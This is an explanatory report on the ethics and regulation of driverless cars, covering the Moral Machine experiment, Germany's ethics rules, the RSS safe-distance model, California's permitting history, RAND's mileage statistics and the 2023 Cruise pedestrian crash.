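The figures on buying are the weakest part of the evidence. Nobody in 2015 could buy such a car, and the surveys asked people about it just after they had imagined it killing them. Bonnefon and colleagues accepted that the public debate had only just begun and that these attitudes might not last. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software anyway. The finding that people want other people's cars to be more self-sacrificing than their own is more reliable, since it appeared in surveys that asked about it in different ways.

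### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 a team that included the same three researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge these cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 each.

Each case showed a driverless car and two possible outcomes, and the visitor clicked the one they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site made up each group of one to five people from a set of 20 characters, which included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor and a criminal.

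Visitors saw the cases in sets of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six attributes, with two cases for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. The site also randomised which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers separate the effects of these factors. If visitors spared children more often than adults, for example, the reason couldn't be that the children were obeying the signal more often.

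Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so when visitors had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times out of four. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or for letting the car stay on course.

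Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their sex, age, education, income, politics and religion slightly strengthened or weakened some preferences but never reversed one. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were.

| Group | Examples | How its answers differed |
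| --- | --- | --- |
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and its overseas territories | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Some of the differences correlated with economic and legal conditions in the countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and visitors from countries with more economic inequality made a bigger distinction between rich and poor characters. Awad and colleagues did not claim to know what caused these correlations.

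The visitors were not a representative sample, because they had found a website about driverless cars and chosen to use it. Awad and colleagues thought the visitors probably resembled the connected, tech-minded people who would adopt the cars early. The researchers also defended the data by pointing out that the groups of countries matched cultural groups that others had already identified. That match supports the comparisons between countries better than it supports the size of any one preference. If the site attracted people in every country who cared unusually little about the elderly, the countries could still be grouped correctly while the 0.49 preference for sparing the young was too high everywhere.

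Visitors also had to choose one group or the other, so a person who believed that age should not count could show this only by choosing for some other reason. Awad and colleagues did not think governments had to follow the results, but they warned that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a driverless car killed children.

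### The German rules

Germany had already taken that position. Its transport minister appointed Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, to chair a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules in June 2017, and the government adopted a plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

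Under the rules, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by improving the brakes or limiting where the cars can drive. When harm is unavoidable, a car must allow damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. According to Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because the choice depends too much on the situation.

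Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. A car that spared a child because of her age would break this rule, yet sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences on the Moral Machine website, where about three in four choices favored it.

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but it also allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The argument for allowing it is that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. Suppose a car will hit either a group of five or one person standing apart, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of being hit is five in six if the car hits the group and one in six if it hits the lone person,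 so before you know which person you are, you would want it to spare the group. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who those few will be.

It attached the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. That is hard to satisfy, because a rule that always spares the larger group shifts risk from people who walk in groups to people who walk alone. Someone who nearly always walks alone could be worse off under that rule.

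The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But it could not agree about situations in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. It recommended further study.

The commission also left the passenger's position unclear. Its example is a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The commission thought that nobody could oblige a passenger to die for others, but also that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. These principles conflict here because the passenger helped create the risk and the children did not.

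### How much a real car knows

All of these cases depend on the car correctly identifying the people in front of it and predicting what will happen to them. Uber's software in Tempe switched between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle, so it could not have compared her age with another person's.

Outcomes are just as uncertain as identities. The people ahead may jump clear, or the person beside the road may jump into the car's path. A tyre must divide its limited grip between steering and braking, so a car that swerves usually brakes less hard and may hit the person beside the road faster than it would have hit the people ahead. The German commission acknowledged that no existing car had the information to compare such harms reliably. Awad and colleagues called their assumption of complete certainty "technologically unrealistic" but said they needed it to keep the project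 manageable.

A car that detects two groups of people early enough to compare them often has time to slow down. Uber's car needed to predict earlier that Herzberg would cross, and ranking possible victims would not have helped it do that.

Awad and colleagues replied that people need to agree in advance on what a car should do in these dilemmas, however rarely they occur. They are right that the software will do something in every situation. But "brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane" is already a rule for these cases, and it has the advantage that the car doesn't have to identify anyone. The drawback is that the car will sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one. That may be acceptable if cars can seldom tell those situations apart from the rest.

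A better reply is that driverless cars distribute risk all the time, in situations where probably nobody will get hurt. Awad and colleagues mention this too, though their experiment did not test it. Take a car that passes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. Moving away from the cyclist brings the car closer to the lorry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving 30 centimetres away from the cyclist would reduce the chance of hitting the cyclist from four in ten million to two, and raise the chance of clipping the lorry from one in ten million to two. On any one trip the difference is negligible. If the fleet makes ten million such passes a year, engineers who choose the wider gap can expect two fewer injured cyclists and one more collision with a lorry, without knowing who any of these people will be.

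Speed works in the same way. A car that needs 29 metres to stop from 20 metres a second needs about 16 from 15 metres a second. Passengers get most of the time saved by driving faster, while people on foot bear much of the risk. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking spared its passengers and the drivers behind them some false alarms, but put anyone who really was in front of the car at greater risk.

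The objection rules out the Moral Machine as a guide to programming, but it leaves the ethical question of how much risk each person should bear. The website's 40 million choices between certain deaths are very little help in answering it, because nobody had to weigh a one-in-a-million risk to a cyclist against 20 seconds of a passenger's time.

### A formula for the safe distance

One engineering answer is to define careful driving and have the car keep to that definition. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology. They wanted a minimum safety standard that every driverless car would have to meet and that outsiders could check.

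The simplest part of the model concerns one car following another. The car in front might brake as hard as it can at any moment. The car behind needs a short time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. After that it brakes, perhaps quite gently. The safe distance is the one at which the car behind still stops in time:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*ₘᵢₙ − *v*f² / 2*b*ₘₐₓ

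Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*f is the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the greatest acceleration during that time. The car behind will brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder, and the car in front at no more than *b*ₘₐₓ. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second and the car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. It then brakes at the gentlest rate, 4 metres per second squared, while the car in front brakes at the hardest, 8. During the response time, the car behind covers 10 metres, plus another 0.4 because it is accelerating. It is then going at 21.5 metres a second and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which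 is a gap of a little over two seconds.

The answer is sensitive to the numbers that go in:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, checked with theorem-proving software, that a car which obeys the model in this direction of travel will not collide with the one ahead. It also describes turning the model into computer code in a way that preserves the proof, and using that code to look for disagreements between the model and simulated driving. The proof is a much stronger guarantee than a good record over test miles, but it holds only if its assumptions do. It no longer applies if worn brakes or an icy road prevent the car behind from braking at 4 metres per second squared.

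The formula also takes the position and speed of the car in front as given, so it cannot correct perception errors. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later attempts to account for uncertain perception.

Choosing the numbers is still partly an ethical decision. Counting on harder braking from the car behind cuts the following distance almost in half and lets more cars use the road, but it makes an emergency stop rougher for that car's passengers and gives the driver behind them less time to react. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the model as a whole. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts, which may well differ between Naples and Oslo.

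According to the RSS proposal, there would be no accidents if every car obeyed the rules. But on real roads, people run red lights and step out from behind vans. RSS can help establish that the driverless car was not to blame for the resulting crash. It does not rank the people the car might hit, so it leaves open the choice of whom to hit when someone else's mistake gives the car no safe option.

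### Sharing out the risk

Another approach is to consider how risk is distributed among people while planning the car's path. The software generates many possible paths. For each one, it estimates the risk to each nearby person by multiplying the probability of a collision with them by how badly it would hurt them. It then chooses the path with the best combination of risks.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner of this kind that aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. It follows recommendations from *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), which an independent group of experts wrote for the European Commission.

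This is difficult because "fairly" can mean several things. In this invented example, a car is about to pass a cyclist as a motorcyclist comes the other way. The numbers are units of risk.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Motorcyclist | Total | Highest individual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Midway between them | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Midway, but faster | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

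A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, who bears nearly all of it. A planner that protects whoever is worst off goes midway. One that only equalises risk goes midway at the higher speed, which is absurd, because all three people are then in more danger than at the lower speed. A sensible planner would combine these principles, but an engineer has to decide how much weight each one gets, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

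The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the motorcyclist had gone by. That would probably reduce everybody's risk but delay the passenger by a few seconds. The planner therefore also has to weigh the passenger's time, because a car that gave time no weight would hardly ever overtake anyone.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners which trade risk against progress usually count only potential harm to the driverless car. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. In the table, a planner that considered only the passenger would pass close to the cyclist, and one that considered only the cyclist would go midway at the lower speed. Switching makes the consequences of each choice visible, which is useful, but it doesn't show which perspective is right. The paper acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to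 define objectively, and therefore hard to measure or control.

These planners also depend on correct predictions. Even a planner that distributed risk perfectly fairly would have assigned Herzberg very little risk and driven on if it had used the predictions Uber's software made about her.

### What the law now requires

Germany and the European Union now have binding rules on unavoidable harm. Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021, and the relevant part of its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, version of May 2026), closely follows the ethics commission. It requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal features.

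The EU's rule comes from a 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It contains the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. The car must also not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than the lives of those inside. In effect, this outlaws the car that participants in the 2015 surveys said they would rather buy. It does not require the car they admired, because a car can give its passenger no priority without being programmed to sacrifice him.

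The EU rule has applied to few vehicles so far, because the approval scheme for driverless cars capped registrations at 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited numbers of self-parking cars in March, but left the rule on unavoidable harm unchanged. It is therefore too early to tell whether buyers will object as the surveys predicted.

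Neither law settles whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five, the question that divided the German commission. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the German act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. A manufacturer could comply with the ban on personal features by minimising the number of victims, always braking in the lane, or choosing at random.

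Under the EU regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take into account the vulnerability of road users. That clearly allows a car to give a cyclist more room than it gives a van. The rule is less clear for an 80-year-old pedestrian, who is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. If the car gave her extra room for that reason, a lawyer could say either that it was accounting for her vulnerability or that it was weighing her by age.

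For ordinary driving, the EU regulation suggests limiting total risk to about one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The regulation also requires cars to keep an appropriate distance from other road users, but it sets no numerical limit on how much of the remaining risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger time.

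## California's path from test permit to paid driverless rides

From September 2014, a company with a permit could test a self-driving car on California's public roads, but it could not sell the car or charge anyone for a ride in it. A 2012 state law had required the DMV to write rules for self-driving cars, with or without a driver inside. The DMV wrote separate rules for testing and deployment, starting with testing. A later draft of its rules defined deployment as use by members of the public, or selling cars, leasing them or charging passengers for rides, outside a testing programme. No company could apply to deploy cars until the DMV finished the deployment rules.

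The DMV also had to decide what would prove a car was safe without a human to correct it, which turned out to be the harder problem.

### Testing with a safety driver

To get a test permit, a company had to take out $5 million of insurance against injury, death and damage. It also had to train its test drivers, who each needed their own permit. Autoblog (2014) reported that the company's permit cost $150 for ten cars and 20 drivers and lasted a year. Eleven companies held test permits by December 2015, and 23 were testing by the time of the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017).

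A driverless taxi would have no safety driver to protect its passengers, so the DMV needed some other reason to believe they would be safe.

### The draft of December 2015

On 16 December 2015 the California DMV published draft deployment rules that would require a human in the driver's seat. According to the DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), that person would need an ordinary driving licence and a special operator certificate. The operator would have to monitor the car at all times, be able to take over immediately, and answer for any traffic violation. TNW's *California DMV's proposal hits the brakes on driverless cars* (2015) reported that the car would also need a steering wheel and pedals.

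The manufacturer would certify that its car met the safety requirements, and an independent organisation would test the car on common driving manoeuvres. The DMV would then issue a three-year permit. During that time the manufacturer could operate or lease the cars but not sell them, and would have to report on their performance every month.

Google, which wanted to offer cars without a wheel or pedals, expressed "grave disappointment" and said the rules would slow a technology that could save many lives. Alex Padilla, who had written the 2012 law as a state senator, also wanted fully driverless cars sooner. He called developing the technology "a moral imperative" in the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Padilla Issues Statement on Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2015). John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, however, was glad that the DMV had insisted on a wheel, pedals and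 a licensed driver who could take over.

The DMV said it had excluded driverless cars because manufacturers needed more experience testing them on public roads. Google had good reason to object, because the DMV's testing rules required a driver in every test car, so no company could get that experience in California. The draft's main safeguard was to make the licensed person in the car responsible for monitoring it constantly, which was weaker protection than it looked. Five months later, Joshua Brown died in Florida in a Tesla that depended on its driver to do the same.

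The DMV reversed its position within a year. Automotive Fleet reported that a revised draft no longer required a human driver to be present at all times and no longer prohibited cars without a steering wheel and pedals. Federal vehicle standards were still an obstacle to such cars.

### Permits for cars with no driver, 2018

California's final rules took effect on 1 April 2018, according to *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.30*. The DMV had filed them on 26 February, three weeks before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The rules added two permits, one for driverless testing and one for deployment, and the DMV decides whether to grant each one.

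For driverless testing, a company has had to replace the safety driver with a remote operator, who monitors the car from elsewhere and can talk to the people in it. Some operators can also drive the car remotely or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but the 2018 rules did not require this. The company must train its operators, and each needs the right class of driving licence for the car. When applying for a permit, the company also gives the DMV a plan for how police and other emergency workers should deal with the car, and a procedure to follow after a collision.

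A deployment permit covers public use and paid rides. The applicant describes the car's operational design domain and supplies similar plans for emergencies and collisions. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.16*, the DMV could refuse a permit if the manufacturer broke the rules or did anything that put public safety at risk. It could later suspend the permit if it decided the cars were unsafe.

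### A second agency for passengers

A company that wants to carry the public also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousine firms and other private passenger services. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes two pilot programmes, created in May 2018, in which companies could offer free rides. In November 2020 the commission added two programmes for paid rides.

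| Service | DMV permit needed | CPUC permit needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free rides with a safety driver | Testing | Drivered Pilot |
| Free rides without a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered Deployment |
| Paid rides without a driver | Deployment | Driverless Deployment |

According to the CPUC's application guide, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024), all four permits require $5 million of insurance, a map of the operational design domain, a drug and alcohol testing programme, and a plan for telling passengers what kind of car they will ride in and getting their consent. The company must also state that it has operated on California roads for at least 30 days under the matching DMV permit. It can meet this requirement with one representative car, which shows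 that the service can run but gives very little evidence of how often it will crash.

Both driverless permits also require a Passenger Safety Plan. In the plan, the company explains how passengers will find the right car, get out safely and reach staff during the ride, and how it will respond if, for example, a hostile stranger approaches the car or a passenger has a heart attack. The plan must also work for disabled passengers.

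CPUC staff receive this plan only for information when the driverless service is free. If the company charges for rides, staff review the plan, the public can comment, and the commissioners vote on whether to issue the permit.

Cruise received the first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022, nearly eight years after testing rules took effect. The CPUC allowed it to use 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could not exceed 30 miles an hour or operate in heavy rain or fog.

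### The vote on San Francisco

Waymo applied for its own, much broader permit in December 2022. It asked to operate in all of San Francisco and part of the county to the south, at any hour, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour. The DMV had already approved this operational design domain.

City agencies objected, arguing that Waymo should expand in steps. They had recorded driverless cars blocking traffic, though most of the cars were not Waymo's. They wanted the CPUC to keep Waymo's cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, limit how quickly the fleet grew, and set standards for companies to meet before each expansion. Waymo had the support of 38 other organisations and individuals, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups for blind people.

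The CPUC explained its reasoning in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). The DMV was responsible for judging whether the car could drive safely, so the commission would not reduce the area or hours the DMV had approved, and it set no limit on fleet size. Because its 2020 decision had deliberately set no performance targets, the commission checked only whether the application was complete and whether the Passenger Safety Plan was reasonable. Waymo did not have to show the CPUC that its cars crashed less often than human drivers.

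San Francisco's agencies argued that Waymo's cars were in injury collisions more often than human drivers. The CPUC replied that this analysis was not rigorous enough. The city appeared to be counting four collisions, all with a safety driver in the car. In three of them, another vehicle had hit Waymo's car from behind, and in the fourth, by Waymo's account, nothing had touched it. The CPUC was right that four minor collisions could not settle the matter, but this also meant that it had no good comparison with human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged this in a statement from the CPUC (2023), though he believed that the technology could make roads safer.

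On 10 August 2023, after two postponements, the commissioners heard more than six hours of public comments. San Francisco's fire department had 55 written reports of driverless taxis interfering with emergency calls, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise, Waymo Get OK for Self-Driving Taxi Fleets in San Francisco*. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reported that San Francisco filed motions to put the approvals on hold.

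The commission followed its rules, but because the DMV assessed the car and the CPUC assessed the service to passengers, neither agency required the companies to address San Francisco's concern about how hundreds of driverless cars would affect its buses and fire engines before expanding. That October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which under CPUC rules also ended its paid driverless service.

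### How many miles would be enough?

The obvious way to prove that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American research institute RAND, calculated how far it would have to be driven.

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than that. The cars must drive so far without a death that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. For very rare events, this distance is close to:

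miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / death rate

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3.0, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, divided by the death rate per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google drove 424,331 miles in the roughly 14 months covered by its first California report, and at that pace would have needed about 770 years.

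Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes no deaths at all. If there were one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million. A safe car could also easily fail the test:

| True death rate of the cars | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| Twice the human rate | 0.2% |
| Same as the human rate | 5% |
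| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

So a regulator who insisted on 275 million miles without a death would reject nearly four out of five systems that were twice as safe as people. A fairer test would allow some deaths and compare the rates, but that takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes:

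| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distances in the last row, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The required distance grows quickly as the cars get closer to human performance, reaching 215 billion miles for deaths if the cars are only 5% better than human drivers.

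The comparison is also harder because both human driving and the software change over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The software changes much faster, and a major update may invalidate some of the evidence from earlier miles. By the time a company finished its 275 million miles, it would probably be about to release a different version of the software from the one it had tested.

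Annual test mileage has grown since Google's first report, but all the companies testing in California drove a combined total of just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that rate they would take about 30 years to reach the 275 million needed, and those miles would be spread across many different systems.

### What companies offer instead

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence. One is simulation, which lets a company repeat a rare situation thousands of times and vary it, for example with a slower pedestrian or a wetter road. As with Google's replays, the result depends on how the engineers expect people to behave, so simulation is better at checking a fix than at finding situations nobody has thought of.

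Closed-course tests use a real car with real sensors, and outsiders can watch. The DMV's 2015 draft would have required an independent organisation to check basic manoeuvres in such a test. This can screen out a car that fails to stop for a dummy stepping off the kerb. But the examiner can try only a limited number of situations, and engineers who know the list can tune the software to pass. Examiners of human drivers can also assume that a person who handles one junction well will understand another. That assumption is risky for a car. Uber's software, for example, could label a pedestrian correctly near a crosswalk and still fail to recognise one pushing a bicycle elsewhere.

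A safety case is a written argument that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a general claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence such as simulations, track tests and road miles. For example, to support the claim that a car will not hit a pedestrian who steps into its lane at a certain distance, the company would have to show that the sensors detect people at that distance in the dark, that the software predicts their movement in time, that the brakes stop the car, and that the car reaches a minimal risk condition if its lidar fails.

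A safety case could have exposed the weakness in Uber's programme before the crash in Tempe. Uber would have had to claim that the operator would brake if the software missed someone, and show that its operators watched the road. It had almost no evidence for this because its supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The main limitation of a safety case is that the company writes it. The company chooses which hazards to discuss and has an incentive to find its own evidence convincing, so the quality of the result depends on the reviewer.

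Companies can also compare minor crashes, which are common enough to count. *Driving to Safety* describes an early attempt by Virginia Tech. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 and been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. The researchers found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers. They could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths, since human driving at the 2013 rate would produce only about one reported injury and a seventieth of a death over that distance.

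Human drivers don't report all their minor crashes, and one estimate put the unreported share at 60%, so a company that reports every scratch will look worse than it is. The larger doubt is whether minor crashes predict deaths. They might if both come from the same mistakes. But a car that other drivers often bump from behind at traffic lights could still be very good at avoiding pedestrians, and one that almost never scrapes a bumper could fail to recognise someone lying in the road.

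### When to approve

Regulators cannot be sure how driverless cars will affect deaths until the cars are in wide use, so they must either approve them under uncertainty or wait for evidence that may never come. *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study, compared allowing the cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are much safer. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions examined, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The totals were about equal only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which RAND considered implausible.

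About 32,700 people died on American roads in 2013. If driverless cars did half of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 1,600 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for safer cars would therefore lead to about 16,000 more deaths, and those cars would have to prevent at least that many additional deaths to make up for the delay.

This argument is convincing if the cars are 10% safer, but if they are 10% more dangerous, approving them would cause an extra 1,600 deaths a year. The mileage figures show that road tests cannot establish which is true beforehand, so advocates of early approval are assuming part of what they need to prove.

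Those who prefer to wait also object that driverless cars put people at risk without their consent. California requires a company to tell passengers that they are about to ride in a driverless car and to get their agreement, but nobody asks the cyclist beside it. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests. Fewer deaths overall would not necessarily make everyone safer either, because a fleet could save many drunk drivers from killing themselves while hitting slightly more pedestrians. Pedestrians don't consent to human drivers, including new and careless ones, as the usual reply points out. But one bad driver endangers the people on one route, while a software fault affects every car in the fleet.

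Approving a small fleet first avoids much of this dilemma. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles. At the human rate, about one person would die every two years. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, there would be roughly one extra death every two years, which is serious but limited. The regulator would see the problem much sooner in the injury figures, because expected injuries would rise from about 38 a year to 77. If the results were good, the regulator could allow more cars.

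Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence came in. California's pilot and deployment permits partly followed this approach, and Cruise's first paid service was small. But in 2023 the commission approved expansion without limiting fleet size or setting performance targets. San Francisco's crash statistics were weak, but its proposal to expand in measured steps was good.

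### The rules of 2026

The California DMV (2025) published draft revised rules in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment. Its vehicles must drive at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 if they are heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also open California to driverless lorries, as the state had previously banned self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads.

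Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement does little to prove that a car is safe. Google could have done it in under two months at its 2015 pace. Human drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance, so a car that crashed ten times as often would still have almost a 40% chance of completing it without a reported crash. The requirement will screen out systems that are obviously unready and companies with hardly any experience.

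Much more depends on the safety case that companies must now submit, which covers their hardware, software and operations. The DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", but Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define the term. Some flexibility makes sense, because a single numerical limit on deaths would be impossible to check. But the DMV's reviewers will in practice decide how safe a car must be, and a company won't know their standard until the reviewers apply it.

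The rules also change what happens when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The 2015 draft would have held the licensed person in the car responsible, but police have nobody to ticket when a car has no driver. Officers can now issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer for a moving violation such as running a red light. The notices help the DMV track violations, and a pattern of violations could reveal a software fault affecting the whole fleet.

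When the DMV sees a danger to the public, it can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, without suspending the permit. It can also limit a fleet that has grown too quickly, though the company can still expand until the DMV acts.

Other changes respond to the complaints from San Francisco's firefighters. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

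Cities still cannot decide how many driverless taxis operate on their streets. The DMV's new rules also leave passenger permits unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so a company that wants to charge for rides still needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC.

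## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, less than two months after the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It had no safety driver or passengers who could have stopped it from moving again.

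Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reviews' timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

### The crash, second by second

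Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, with a Nissan Sentra in the lane to its left. Both set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman began to cross in front of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from contact | What happened | Cruise car's speed, miles an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
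| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
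| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with her underneath | 0 |

Cruise's software labelled this woman a pedestrian 38 seconds before the car hit her and tracked her steadily until the Nissan struck her. It also correctly predicted that she would finish crossing the car's lane in time. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, had kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg.

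The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still in its lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, under which drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must slow down or do whatever else is needed for that person's safety. That wording leaves some room for argument, because the car's prediction of her path was right. But a driver who waited until she was safe before speeding up would have been going more slowly when the Nissan hit her.

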